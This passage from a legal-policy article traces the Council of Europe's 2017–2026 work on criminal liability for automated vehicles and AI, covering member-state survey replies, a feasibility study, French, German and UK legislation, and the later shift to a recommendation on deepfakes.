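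The Council of Europe asked governments whether their law dealt with this situation, which it called criminal "contributory negligence". This was a poor choice of term, because in English law it usually means the victim's own carelessness. The draft's term, "complicity in negligence", was clearer. Gless reported that most states seemed to have no such concept in their criminal law. In some others, the rules on complicity are so broad that an accomplice's contribution need not have caused the result, which could extend liability very far. She gave the example of a car that receives a wrong speed limit from its map, 100 km/h instead of 80, while a weak sensor misreads the signs. She suggested that courts might measure each party's share of the negligence and consider it in sentencing, though this would help only where they could convict someone.

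She also suggested considering new offences, such as recklessness in producing or training an AI system and negligence in monitoring a product after its sale. These would help more because they would punish the careless conduct itself, so the prosecutor would not need to prove that it had caused a particular death. In the example, both companies could then be guilty. But such offences could also apply to engineers whose mistakes had never hurt anyone, so legislators would need to limit them to serious breaches.

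In the version where the filter ignores bags, causation is much less of an obstacle, and the case depends on carelessness and accepted risk. The engineers had a respectable reason for the filter, because a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a collision behind it. But they could have foreseen that people carry bags. A court would ask whether they had tested the filter on pedestrians with luggage, and whether a narrower filter would have prevented the false braking just as well. If they had skipped an obvious test, "socially accepted risk" should not protect them.

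### What the governments reported

Only Austria, Germany, France and Switzerland had adopted or were planning general provisions on using automated driving. More countries regulated test projects, often case by case. Italy's "smart road" decree of 2018, for instance, allowed tests but kept the owner and the driver jointly liable under administrative and civil law. The rest relied on general criminal law.

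Criminal liability centred on the driver in every state, but states defined "driver" differently. Some counted only the person behind the wheel. Others included remote drivers, operators or people monitoring the vehicle, and some test schemes treated the permit holder as a driver. A broad definition fills part of the gap in liability that arises when the person in the front seat is no longer driving, but it can also make people liable who have little control over the vehicle, such as an operator watching several cars on a screen.

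States rejected punishment without fault, even where they accepted strict liability in civil law. Gless added that the United Kingdom, which had not replied to the survey, traditionally took a slightly different approach. Some governments thought it might be unfair to hold human drivers liable for whatever an "autopilot" did in a car not certified as self-driving. If states maintain both positions, they cannot close the gap in criminal liability simply by making the driver or the producer liable for every death.

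Corporate liability could fill more of the gap, but in most member states it did not extend to traffic crimes. The final questionnaire no longer asked directly about companies' general liability, so this finding probably rests on a box for producers in a question about fatal accidents, and on what governments chose to add. It is still one of the most important results, because where the law treats traffic offences as things a human driver does, such as texting or driving drunk, prosecutors may be unable to prosecute the company behind the software even when they have good evidence against it.

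The replies on accepted risk varied most:

- Some states recognised the idea through legal scholarship, without an explicit basis in statute.
- Some had written a version of it into their criminal codes, as "legally admissible risk" or "justified economic risk". The person taking the risk has to do everything possible to prevent damage and keep up with science and technology.
- Some granted impunity during a scientific or technological test phase.
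- Others rejected it, or did not apply it to traffic crimes.

The protection in the codes may not apply when human lives are in danger, which would make it useless in the example case and in most cases that matter for automated driving. In July 2020 some delegations still said that the notion was neither widely known nor legally clear, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd meeting of the Working Group of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

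Gless illustrated the cross-border side of accepted risk with the example of a drive over the Pont de l'Europe, the Rhine bridge between Germany and France. The driver has a stroke halfway across, and his lane-keeping assistant steers the car into the French port district, where it hits a pedestrian. The driver is unlikely to be guilty in either country unless he had warning of the stroke. The assistant worked as its makers intended, and on another day it might have kept him from crashing into the barrier. If French and German law differ on whether society accepts such a risk, the makers' liability could depend on which country the car stopped in.

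All the states accepted that someone needed to monitor and store driving data, and those that regulated automated driving generally required a recorder in the car. They had not dealt with the consequences for criminal trials, such as how to reconcile a compulsory recorder with a driver's privacy and right against self-incrimination. A recorder also might not resolve the example case, because it may show who was driving but not which of two defects was decisive. Most states expected to rely on their traditional rules for challenging evidence, including the right to call an expert for the defence. Gless doubted that these rules were adequate for testing the new data, and had the same doubt about data from devices already in use, such as digital breathalysers and speed cameras.

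No state planned to introduce e-personhood. The draft questionnaire had also included a question about whether scholars were discussing it, but the final version covered only lawmakers' plans.

### From the replies to a treaty

The assessment nevertheless recommended "possibly an evaluation of the option of a e-personhood". This appears in a list of subjects for new regulation, after a statement that member states agreed such regulation was needed, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that governments had asked for it. Gless argued that people might lose trust in the law if a robot killed someone and criminal law did not respond. That concern is reasonable, but convicting a car would be a poor way to address it. The victim's family would not learn whether the manufacturer had been careless, and the manufacturer might welcome a defendant that drew attention away from its own decisions.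 The working group excluded the idea in 2020 because no state was considering it.

The evidence that governments supported an instrument has a similar weakness, because none of the 11 questions asked whether they wanted one. In the assessment, Gless attributed the recommendation to the working group, which had "considered and agreed" that the Council of Europe should prepare an instrument of unspecified form. But she placed it first among the "preliminary findings based on an analysis of the replies". The table of contents still calls that part "Endorsement of a CoE instrument", although the heading in the text no longer includes the word "endorsement". As evidence, she cited the high response rate, the detail of the replies and a favourable memorandum from a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. But a government may answer carefully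 because it is interested in the subject or wants to explain that its own law works well.

The assessment reports agreement that new rules would be necessary, at the latest when cars drive without a human driver. Those rules could equally be national ones. The agreement also seems weaker in the conclusions, where some states consider traditional law sufficient and others prefer to wait for the technology.

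The AI survey did not ask states whether they wanted a new instrument, although the CDPC asked a similar question in its survey on victims' rights. That survey, published in the Council of Europe's *Replies to the Questionnaire on the Rights of Victims* (2019), asked whether states would "in principle, favour" new guidelines, yes or no. According to the Council of Europe's list of decisions, the Bureau learned in October 2019 that the replies showed no consensus on the need for a new instrument. At the same meeting, it told the AI working group to propose a follow-up to its own survey on 7 November. There is no sign that anyone left the question out of the AI survey for tactical reasons, and a survey meant to map the law did not strictly need it. But without it, the replies could show only that national laws differed and had gaps. They cannot support the claim by Kleijssen, the Council of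 Europe director, in July 2020 that there was a "clear wish among most member States" for a binding instrument.

Better support for his claim came from the plenary of 3 to 6 December 2019, where government delegates could speak for their own states. Gless presented the replies, and the delegates put AI first among the committee's priorities. They also heard that another body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), was already studying a general legal framework for AI. The delegates then instructed the working group to study the feasibility of an instrument on AI and criminal law, "preferably a convention", according to the Council of Europe, and to identify its scope and main elements. They gave this instruction before the conference that was supposed to consider whether Europe needed such an instrument "or not".

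## From a planned convention to a wider mandate on AI, 2020 to 2026

The working group spent much of 2020 on its feasibility study, again with Gless as rapporteur. In the version of 4 September, the Council of Europe called an instrument on AI and criminal law "highly desirable, and the wish of member states". It cited the 2019 questionnaire for that wish, although the questionnaire had not asked whether states wanted an instrument. Six years later the CDPC had produced no instrument on automated driving and was drafting guidance on deepfakes.

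### The feasibility study

The group said that laws that kept the driver responsible for everything might be unfair. It said that laws that let the driver look away did not settle who is responsible if someone dies even though everybody complied. They also did not settle how careless a driver must be before disobeying the system becomes a crime, since the driver may have had too little time or not understood the instruction.

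The group wanted states to settle these matters within a common framework that would leave each country's system of liability in place. When a car crosses a border, its software may not detect that the law has changed. Common rules would let manufacturers and users know their legal position without waiting for courts to decide case by case. States would also find it easier to obtain evidence from each other and to transfer proceedings.

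The point about evidence is the best argument for a treaty on criminal law in particular, because a prosecutor who needs crash data from a company abroad depends on the other state's help. A driver who wants to know whether he may read at the wheel in the next country mainly needs compatible traffic rules, which can come from other agreements. The group noted that the parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic had voted for an amendment under which an approved automated system can satisfy the rule that every moving vehicle must have a driver.

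The group replied to the objection that regulation was premature by saying that states should weigh it against the benefit of guiding the technology while engineers were still developing it. It added that liability questions were already arising and that an instrument would take "at least several months" to prepare, an estimate that proved far too low. These are fair reasons to start talking, but weaker ones for new criminal law. The study cites no prosecution that failed for lack of a rule, and legislators who write a duty of care before they know how the cars fail may write the wrong one.

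The group kept the subject narrow. Besides e-personhood, it excluded civil and administrative liability because they are separate legal fields, and cybersecurity because another committee dealt with it. It left the justice system's own use of AI, such as predictive policing and facial identification, to other bodies. These exclusions mostly avoided duplication. The group also excluded the armed forces, writing that citizens' criminal liability arises only in civilian applications. This reason is less convincing, since soldiers can commit crimes with machines too. The group did not keep strictly to the exclusion of cybersecurity either, since it suggested elsewhere in the study that endangering traffic by hacking might have to become a new offence.

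The study offered options for discussion on liability but no draft rules. Users might be liable for disregarding the system, for example by not taking back control within a reasonable time or ignoring a drowsiness alert. States could also agree on what should trigger a criminal investigation, such as a specific form of negligence or a certain amount of harm or level of automation.

Producers might be liable for flaws in design or training. One possible new crime was "speeding by faulty training of a speed assistant", which would apply when the assistant accelerates in a residential area for no plausible reason. Prosecutors could then act before anyone died. But a single training error might make thousands of cars speed, and the group did not discuss whether that would be a single offence or a separate one for each car.

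Service providers might be liable for supplying incorrect map data or sensor information. The group did not decide how negligent a provider would have to be, or how serious the damage, for liability to apply. Most producers and providers are companies, and the group saw that existing corporate liability would not simply extend to these cases. Some states cannot put a company on trial, and in most countries a company is liable only if a human representing it has done wrong. The prosecutor would therefore still have to find a culpable person inside the company, the difficulty that led to the idea of a responsibility gap.

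The group also suggested making data recorders compulsory and requiring manufacturers to disclose codes, settings and training data under judicial oversight. Driving schools could teach people to use automated cars. States could license developers and suspend the licence if a major risk of crime emerged. The group preferred this to banning a system outright. Licensing might well prevent more deaths than a new offence would, because an authority can act before an accident, but it belongs more to administrative law than to the criminal law that the instrument was meant to cover.

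In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly adopted Resolution 2346, on the legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles, and supported the CDPC's work on criminal liability. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments, which would have to negotiate any treaty.

### The retreat from a convention

The original plan called for an international conference before drafting began, and in September 2020 the working group still listed the conference as the next step. There is no sign that it took place. By November 2021 a drafting committee was meeting, chaired by Jesper Hjortenberg of Denmark.

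Hjortenberg suggested that a convention limited to vehicles might be the best choice, because cars cross borders and the subject involved central questions of criminal law. Some delegations agreed, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). Others worried about a binding text and thought it too early to discuss the instrument's form. CAHAI, the general AI committee, was about to end, and its successor had no mandate yet. Other organisations were working on the same problems. Above all, nobody had settled what the instrument should contain, including how to deal with evidence and with traffic rules that still differed between countries.

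The differing traffic rules supported both sides. If one country lets drivers look away and its neighbour does not, there is no common duty of care on which to base a treaty on negligence. But these differences were also the main reason for wanting a treaty. There was no consensus, so Hjortenberg postponed the choice, and the committee first asked for a framework document outlining the content.

Gless presented the document, which contained possible provisions on substantive law, procedure and cooperation between states, in Paris in June 2022. The committee discussed six articles on driving offences in detail and saw value in them, but several members found the chapter on substantive criminal law too broad. Some states were still reluctant to accept a convention, "at least [at] this stage", and the committee agreed to work towards a recommendation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting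 Report* (2022).

The report does not record why those particular states were reluctant, but members did say that the text had to be consistent with what the European Union and CAHAI's successor were preparing, and that an instrument could quickly become obsolete. The argument for a recommendation was that it would guide states that had few rules of their own or were outside the EU. The committee therefore decided to soften the language of the framework document and to propose becoming a permanent working group that would meet once or twice a year to follow developments.

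A recommendation is easier to replace than a convention when the technology changes, so choosing one was a reasonable response to the worry about obsolescence. It helps much less in cross-border cases. If a state refuses to hand over crash data for lack of dual criminality, a foreign prosecutor cannot overcome the refusal by citing a non-binding recommendation.

The recommendation on driving does not seem to have been completed either. *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024) lists the CDPC's earlier achievements as the feasibility study and the working group's preparatory work. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez would hardly have left out a finished recommendation on the same subject.

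### What France, Germany and the United Kingdom did

Some governments legislated without waiting for the Council of Europe. France adopted two ordinances in April 2021 and presented them to the drafting committee that November. The first extended the driver's protection under the 2019 test rules to ordinary use, and made the manufacturer liable for unintentional death or injury if a fault is proven. It refers to the criminal code's general definition of fault, so a technical defect alone is not enough. With this ordinance, France answered the concept papers' question of who should be responsible in the driver's place more directly than the other two countries did. The second ordinance covers access to the car's data after an accident, including, as the Council of Europe noted, its potential use in criminal proceedings.

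Germany already had rules for level 3 from 2017, and its 2021 law on autonomous driving covers level 4 vehicles that operate in approved areas without a driver. A "technical supervisor", who must be human, can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The law defines what this supervisor has to do, which resolves the question about remote operators in the 2019 survey. It also gives the vehicle's keeper and manufacturer duties such as maintenance and risk assessment.

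The German law did not create a special offence for deaths caused by these vehicles. According to the Council of Europe, Jochen Goerdeler, speaking for Germany at the Paris meeting, said that negligent killing and negligent bodily harm were the most relevant offences. He added that responsibility shifted from the driver to the keeper as driving became autonomous. Courts still have to decide when a breach of the new duties is serious enough to be a crime, but they no longer have to define those duties themselves. This approach is close to the one Gless had favoured since 2016.

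The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person in the car. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to take control but is not driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The immunity ends if the system signals the user to take over and the time for doing so runs out. It does not cover duties such as insuring the car. The immunity rests on much the same principle that Gless presented to the CDPC in 2018. Much of the Act needed further regulations before it could take effect.

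Penney Lewis, who presented the proposal in Paris for the Law Commissions, said it was meant to create a "no-blame safety culture". The Act still makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences are narrower than those Gless suggested in 2019 because they concern dishonesty towards the regulator, which is easier to prove than carelessness in design.

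The three laws would lead to different results in the questionnaire's example of the pedestrian whose bag the sensors had been tuned to ignore. In France the driver would not be criminally liable, and the prosecutor would have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. The German law of 2021 would not apply because the car has a driver on board, so the 2017 rules would still decide the driver's duties. In Britain the user-in-charge would not be criminally liable. The company would be guilty of the new offence if it had known about the problem with bags and hidden it. If it had been careless but hidden nothing, it would probably not be liable unless its failings were gross enough for corporate manslaughter.

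In the version of the example with two possible causes, the French manufacturer now has the role that the permit holder had for test cars, so it matters less which part failed. Under each of the three laws, there can still be fatal accidents for which no one is criminally liable.

### The mandate widens to AI in general

In 2024 CAHAI's successor completed a general treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It requires states to ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, but lets them choose how and creates no criminal offences. By June 2026 it had 20 signatories, and the EU had ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe. It needs five ratifications to enter into force.

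The Committee of Ministers had meanwhile told the CDPC to draft a legal instrument on criminal liability for the use of AI by the end of 2025. Gless and Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez, a Spanish judge, wrote their discussion paper for the November 2024 plenary as independent experts, so it did not represent the Council of Europe's position. The self-driving car was now one example among many, in which it fails to recognise a sled crossing a motorway.

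Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez distinguished four situations:

- People use AI as a tool for an existing crime, such as murder or theft, which existing law can often cover.
- People use AI to do harm in new ways, for instance with sexual deepfakes or with "dark AI" built for hacking.
- People use AI in good faith and it causes harm, as when a chatbot slanders someone or a trading system manipulates a market by accident.
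- People design, train or deploy AI in breach of the Framework Convention's obligations.

Only the good-faith cases continue the original problem of the automated car. For these cases, the paper repeated the 2019 questionnaire's dilemma between blaming nobody and blaming the producer for everything. It also included the tiger analogy that the questionnaire had left out, and suggested a limit on liability much like the one Gless proposed in 2016.

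They also tried to define socially acceptable risk, which had caused much debate in 2019. The definition was to include risks that were unknown or totally unforeseeable by the accepted state of the art. Their example was a useful chatbot that gives wrong and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. But a developer who can state that rate knows the risk quite well, and at a million questions a day the chatbot would make about a hundred such mistakes daily. The developer may still deserve protection because of the chatbot's benefits, but that is a different reason from ignorance of the risk, and a prosecutor would have to know which reason counts.

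The paper gave corporate liability only a few lines, on the ground that the issue was not specific to AI. That is true, but the paper did not address the gap in corporate liability for traffic crimes that the 2019 survey had found.

### The 2025 survey

The CDPC approved a new questionnaire in June 2025. In the draft, the Council of Europe at last asked governments directly whether they saw a need for an international instrument, a "Convention on AI and Crimes" modelled on the Cybercrime Convention. Most of the other questions concerned deepfakes, dark AI, copyright and whether using AI should lead to a heavier sentence. The draft had one short question on whether states needed specific measures for the "negligence dilemma", and it did not include a long hypothetical accident like the one used in 2019.

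In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Belgium reported that a user's liability for negligence was uncertain unless the user had full control of the system or none. It added that the more people had helped to create a system, the harder it was to identify who was responsible, and that harm was harder to foresee when a system kept evolving. Although it recognised this old problem, Belgium thought that a convention on the criminal aspects was "not necessarily" needed, partly because nobody can punish an AI system. That is a weak reason, since the proposed convention was meant to deal with people who commit crimes through AI.

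By the plenary of November 2025, 27 states had replied, and the deadline for the instrument had moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. The two experts were preparing a mapping study of the replies. The plenary asked the working group to assess whether states needed a common instrument.

The working group met on 18 December and concluded from the study that AI in criminal law was too broad a subject for a single instrument. The secretariat proposed concentrating on deepfakes, which worried member states most, and the group agreed. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) reported that half of the responding states knew of investigations or court cases involving crimes committed or facilitated with AI. Of the offences reported, 77% involved sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

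These figures are a good reason to act on deepfakes, but they are little evidence of whether the older problem had gone away. The survey covered crimes, and a death for which prosecutors can find no culprit may never become a criminal case. A count of criminal cases will therefore tend to miss the accidents that the CDPC set out to study in 2017.

### A recommendation on deepfakes

In January 2026 the working group sent a further questionnaire to its 19 national delegations, and 16 replied. Twelve supported an instrument on deepfakes, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one, and two did not answer that question. Eleven delegations favoured a recommendation, four a protocol to an existing convention and three a new convention, though they could apparently choose more than one form. Peralta Gutiérrez fairly called the replies highly representative of the working group, but they came from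 only about a third of the Council of Europe's member states.

Twelve delegations wanted the instrument to cover sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the same number wanted it to cover simulated child sexual abuse. Support was lower, at eight delegations, for covering deepfakes that mislead the public and threaten democracy, public order or security, partly because of concern for freedom of expression.

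The objections were similar to those that delegations had raised about cars. The Netherlands said its criminal law applied regardless of the technology used, and asked which gaps existing treaties left. Norway saw no urgent need for a new instrument, and thought deepfakes were too narrow a subject for a convention, which might also take a long time to enter into force. The United Kingdom disputed the questionnaire's description of the focus on deepfakes as "unanimously agreed". Its reply said that delegations in December had disagreed about whether to pursue any instrument and what it should cover.

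A majority of the working group confirmed in February that the text would be a recommendation. The Council of Europe reported in June that the group had examined a first draft in May and widened its scope from sexually explicit images to intimate ones. Peralta Gutiérrez had proposed limiting the text to the *intentional* creation, dissemination or use of such material. With that limit, the text would not apply to a careless car manufacturer or to anyone else whose AI system harms people by accident.

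The working group planned to go through a revised draft section by section in October 2026. The next plenary was due to meet from 24 to 26 November, according to the Council of Europe (2026). No adopted recommendation had appeared by early December.
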